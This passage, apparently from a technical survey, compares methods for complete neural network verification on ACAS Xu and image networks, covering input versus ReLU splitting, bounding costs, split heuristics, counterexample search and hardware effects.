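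A much larger gain seems to come from avoiding linear programs altogether. DPNeurifyFV, which bounds regions with symbolic expressions, averaged 0.3 seconds per solved instance on a single thread. BaBSB took six times as long for just one region. The two programs ran on different computers and differ in many other ways, so we can only infer how much of the gap comes from using bounds that are faster to compute.

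### What a common implementation controls for

Liu and colleagues also ran their Julia versions on an ACAS Xu network, but tested only property 10, which requires clear of conflict to have the lowest score when the intruder is far away. They fixed the heading and both speeds, so only the distance and the angle could vary. For methods that couldn't handle the full output condition, they compared clear of conflict with one other advisory. They gave each method 24 hours.

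| Method | Time (s) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ConvDual | 0.0004 | holds |
| ILP | 0.013 | unknown |
| ReluVal | 0.02 | unknown |
| Duality | 0.05 | holds |
| MaxSens | 0.44 | violated |
| Reluplex | 2,911 | holds |

Planet and six other methods reached the time limit. The property holds, so MaxSens, which over-approximates the set of possible outputs, gave a wrong answer.

ConvDual computes the fast bound once, without splitting. It proved the simplified property almost seven million times as fast as Reluplex, so an easy property needs very little work if the bound is good enough. FastLin uses the same kind of bound within a search, but it had not finished after 24 hours. A difference that large must come from other parts of the programs.

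Writing every method in one language removes differences between languages such as C++ and Python, and all the methods can read the same network and run on the same computer. But the new versions may not be as good as the originals. Liu and colleagues put readability before speed. Their Reluplex splits a neuron as soon as it finds a violation, without first trying the repairs that distinguished the original, and it stores its constraints less efficiently. Their Planet looks for conflicts only after it has assigned a state to every neuron, whereas the original checks along the way and can abandon a bad combination early.

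The original programs also did much better on the full property. Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal took 11 seconds on several cores, while the Julia version returned "unknown" on the simplified property, presumably because it stopped splitting too soon. The survey's ACAS Xu times are therefore poor evidence about which method is fastest. Its measurements of bounds are more useful because they time a single calculation instead of a whole search.

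### Five inputs or 784

Halving each of d inputs once gives 2^d boxes, which is only 32 for ACAS Xu but about 10^236 for a digit image with 784 pixels. A verifier can split only a few of the pixels, but then the ranges inside the network hardly change.

If a neuron in the first layer adds up d inputs with the same weight and range, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by 1/(2d). That is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for 784. Fixing an unstable neuron as active or inactive removes all of that neuron's relaxation error, however many inputs the network has.

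BaBSB also takes longer to choose a split when there are more inputs, because it computes two quick bounds per input. That makes 10 bounds for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for a digit image.

Bunel and colleagues tested this on two image networks with 1,226 and 4,804 neurons. They began with properties that Gurobi could solve within 100 seconds and gave the other methods the same limit. BaBSB solved some of them but did much worse than Gurobi. BaBSR, which splits neurons, was the best method overall. It uses a single backward pass through the network to estimate the benefit of splitting every neuron.

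Splitting neurons was not enough by itself. Reluplex, Planet, reluBaB and Neurify all split neurons on these networks, but none solved any of the easy properties. Computing bounds took reluBaB too long. On the smaller network, one linear program for the output took 0.17 seconds. If each of the 1,226 neurons needed two linear programs of that size, rebuilding the relaxation once would take about seven minutes. The same method took less than two seconds per region on ACAS Xu.

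More recent papers on image networks mostly do not use input splitting. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* considers only ReLU splitting because it is far more efficient when there are many inputs. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also considers only ReLU splitting and refers to the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth in the number of boxes with the number of inputs.

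Input splitting doesn't always work best on networks with few inputs, however. Bunel and colleagues built 81 test problems, called TwinStream, from networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller one, subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so its output always equals that constant. BaB and BaBSB did worst on these problems, and Gurobi did best. The relaxation treats the two copies separately, so its bounds don't account for the cancellation. Fixing a neuron in one copy can also fix the matching neuron in the other, which is probably why splitting neurons works better here.

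Input splitting has a small measured advantage on ACAS Xu. BaB was slightly better than reluBaB, and Marabou completed five more proofs with input splitting than with ReLU splitting. Both results may not reflect the main benefit of input splitting. It keeps every region a box, so a program such as ReluVal or α,β-CROWN can bound the region without a linear solver or extra multipliers. BaB and reluBaB both used linear programs for every region, so comparing them could not show this benefit.

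### Choosing where to split

Input splitting also let Bunel and colleagues use BaBSB's quick estimates, because the fast bound was designed for regions where each input has its own fixed range. These estimates cut the number of regions about tenfold. ReluVal and DPNeurifyFV also became at least several times faster with a better rule for choosing which input to split.

*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) objects to ReluVal's rule because the upper bound on an input's slope may be far above any slope the network actually has, or may be reached only in a tiny part of the box. It also argues that the rule should be based on the relaxed neurons, since the error comes from them.

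The alternative from Rubies-Royo and colleagues uses shadow prices, which measure how much the best value of a linear program changes when one of its limits moves slightly. Linear solvers compute them along with the solution. For each side of the input box, the shadow prices show how much the ranges of the relaxed neurons would tighten if that side moved inwards. Rubies-Royo and colleagues report that this rule considerably reduced the number of regions and the solve time on ACAS Xu.

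Choosing better neurons to split has produced smaller gains on ACAS Xu. In *Learning to Split*, Maya Swisa and Guy Katz trained a program to choose which neuron Marabou should split next. The program first imitated existing rules and then learned from its own attempts, with a larger penalty for choices that led to large searches. They tested it on the 180 standard instances and on 3,000 questions about whether small changes to an input could change the advisory of N1,1, with one core and a one-hour limit for each run.

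The learned rule reduced the average time by 5.88 to 56.20% compared with Marabou's existing rules, making Marabou at most 2.3 times as fast. The gain may be larger, because the averages count every timeout as one hour. The averages also exclude about two hours of training for each of the two sets. Marabou's existing rules were already good, whereas BaBSB's tenfold reduction is relative to the simple rule of halving the widest range.

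A verifier can also choose at each step whether to split an input or a neuron. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much each input and each unstable neuron contributes to the size of the computed output set, then splits the one with the highest estimate.

### Finding counterexamples quickly

A quick search for counterexamples helps most when a solver would otherwise find one only at the end of its main search. Planet reports a counterexample only after it has assigned a state to every neuron, and it found none on ACAS Xu within two hours. BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB test random points in every region, and they solved most SAT problems very quickly but left a few unsolved.

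This comparison involves different programs, but tests within single tools support the same conclusion. nnenum found 34 more counterexamples with depth-first search, and better test points halved DPNeurifyFV's time on SAT instances. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 counterexamples without splitting, so most of the SAT instances need only a standard attack.

The others can depend heavily on luck. In the 2025 competition times that Kaulen and colleagues list, all seven tools found a counterexample for one instance of property 2 within about 2.5 seconds, not counting start-up. The same property was much harder for some of them on N1,5, the instance that kept PyRAT from a perfect score.

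Bunel and colleagues found that the way they posed the problem to Gurobi affected whether its answers were correct. They tested it on 500 problems from a network that predicts vehicle collisions. When the solver searched for any point with a margin of zero or less, it sometimes returned a point with a margin of exactly zero that was not a real counterexample. It solved all 500 problems correctly when it minimized the margin and stopped only at a negative value.

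Better counterexample search doesn't directly help with the other 139 instances, where a verifier has to prove that no point in the box is a counterexample. It can explain large gains on property 2, where most instances are SAT, but not the fall in solve times from hours to seconds on property 1.

### What did parallel hardware add?

The largest gains did not require parallel hardware. BaBSB was two orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on one core, and DPNeurifyFV later solved nearly all of the 180 instances in seconds on one thread. Extra cores reduced the wall-clock times of nnenum and Marabou, but mostly by dividing the same work among them.

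The GPU's contribution to the speedup is harder to determine, because PyRAT's software and hardware changed at the same time. Running the same version of α,β-CROWN with and without a GPU would be a better test, but most of its time on the standard instances is overhead, so the difference would probably show up only on the few hard ones.

### Why the gains can't be multiplied

The improvements affect each other. A rule for choosing splits works better when the bounds it relies on are tighter. On the TwinStream problems, Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSR chose splits badly because its bounds were loose, while reluBaB took too long to compute tight ones. A version of BaBSR that used linear programs to refine the bounds of only one layer after each split did better than both.

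A clever splitting rule can also matter less when bounds are quick to compute. For the first 20 seconds, α,β-CROWN simply splits the widest input range, as BaB does, and it still solves most ACAS Xu instances in that time. When bounding a region takes microseconds instead of seconds, a verifier can make many unnecessary splits and still finish quickly. The tenfold saving from BaBSB's estimates therefore may not carry over to a verifier that bounds its regions differently.
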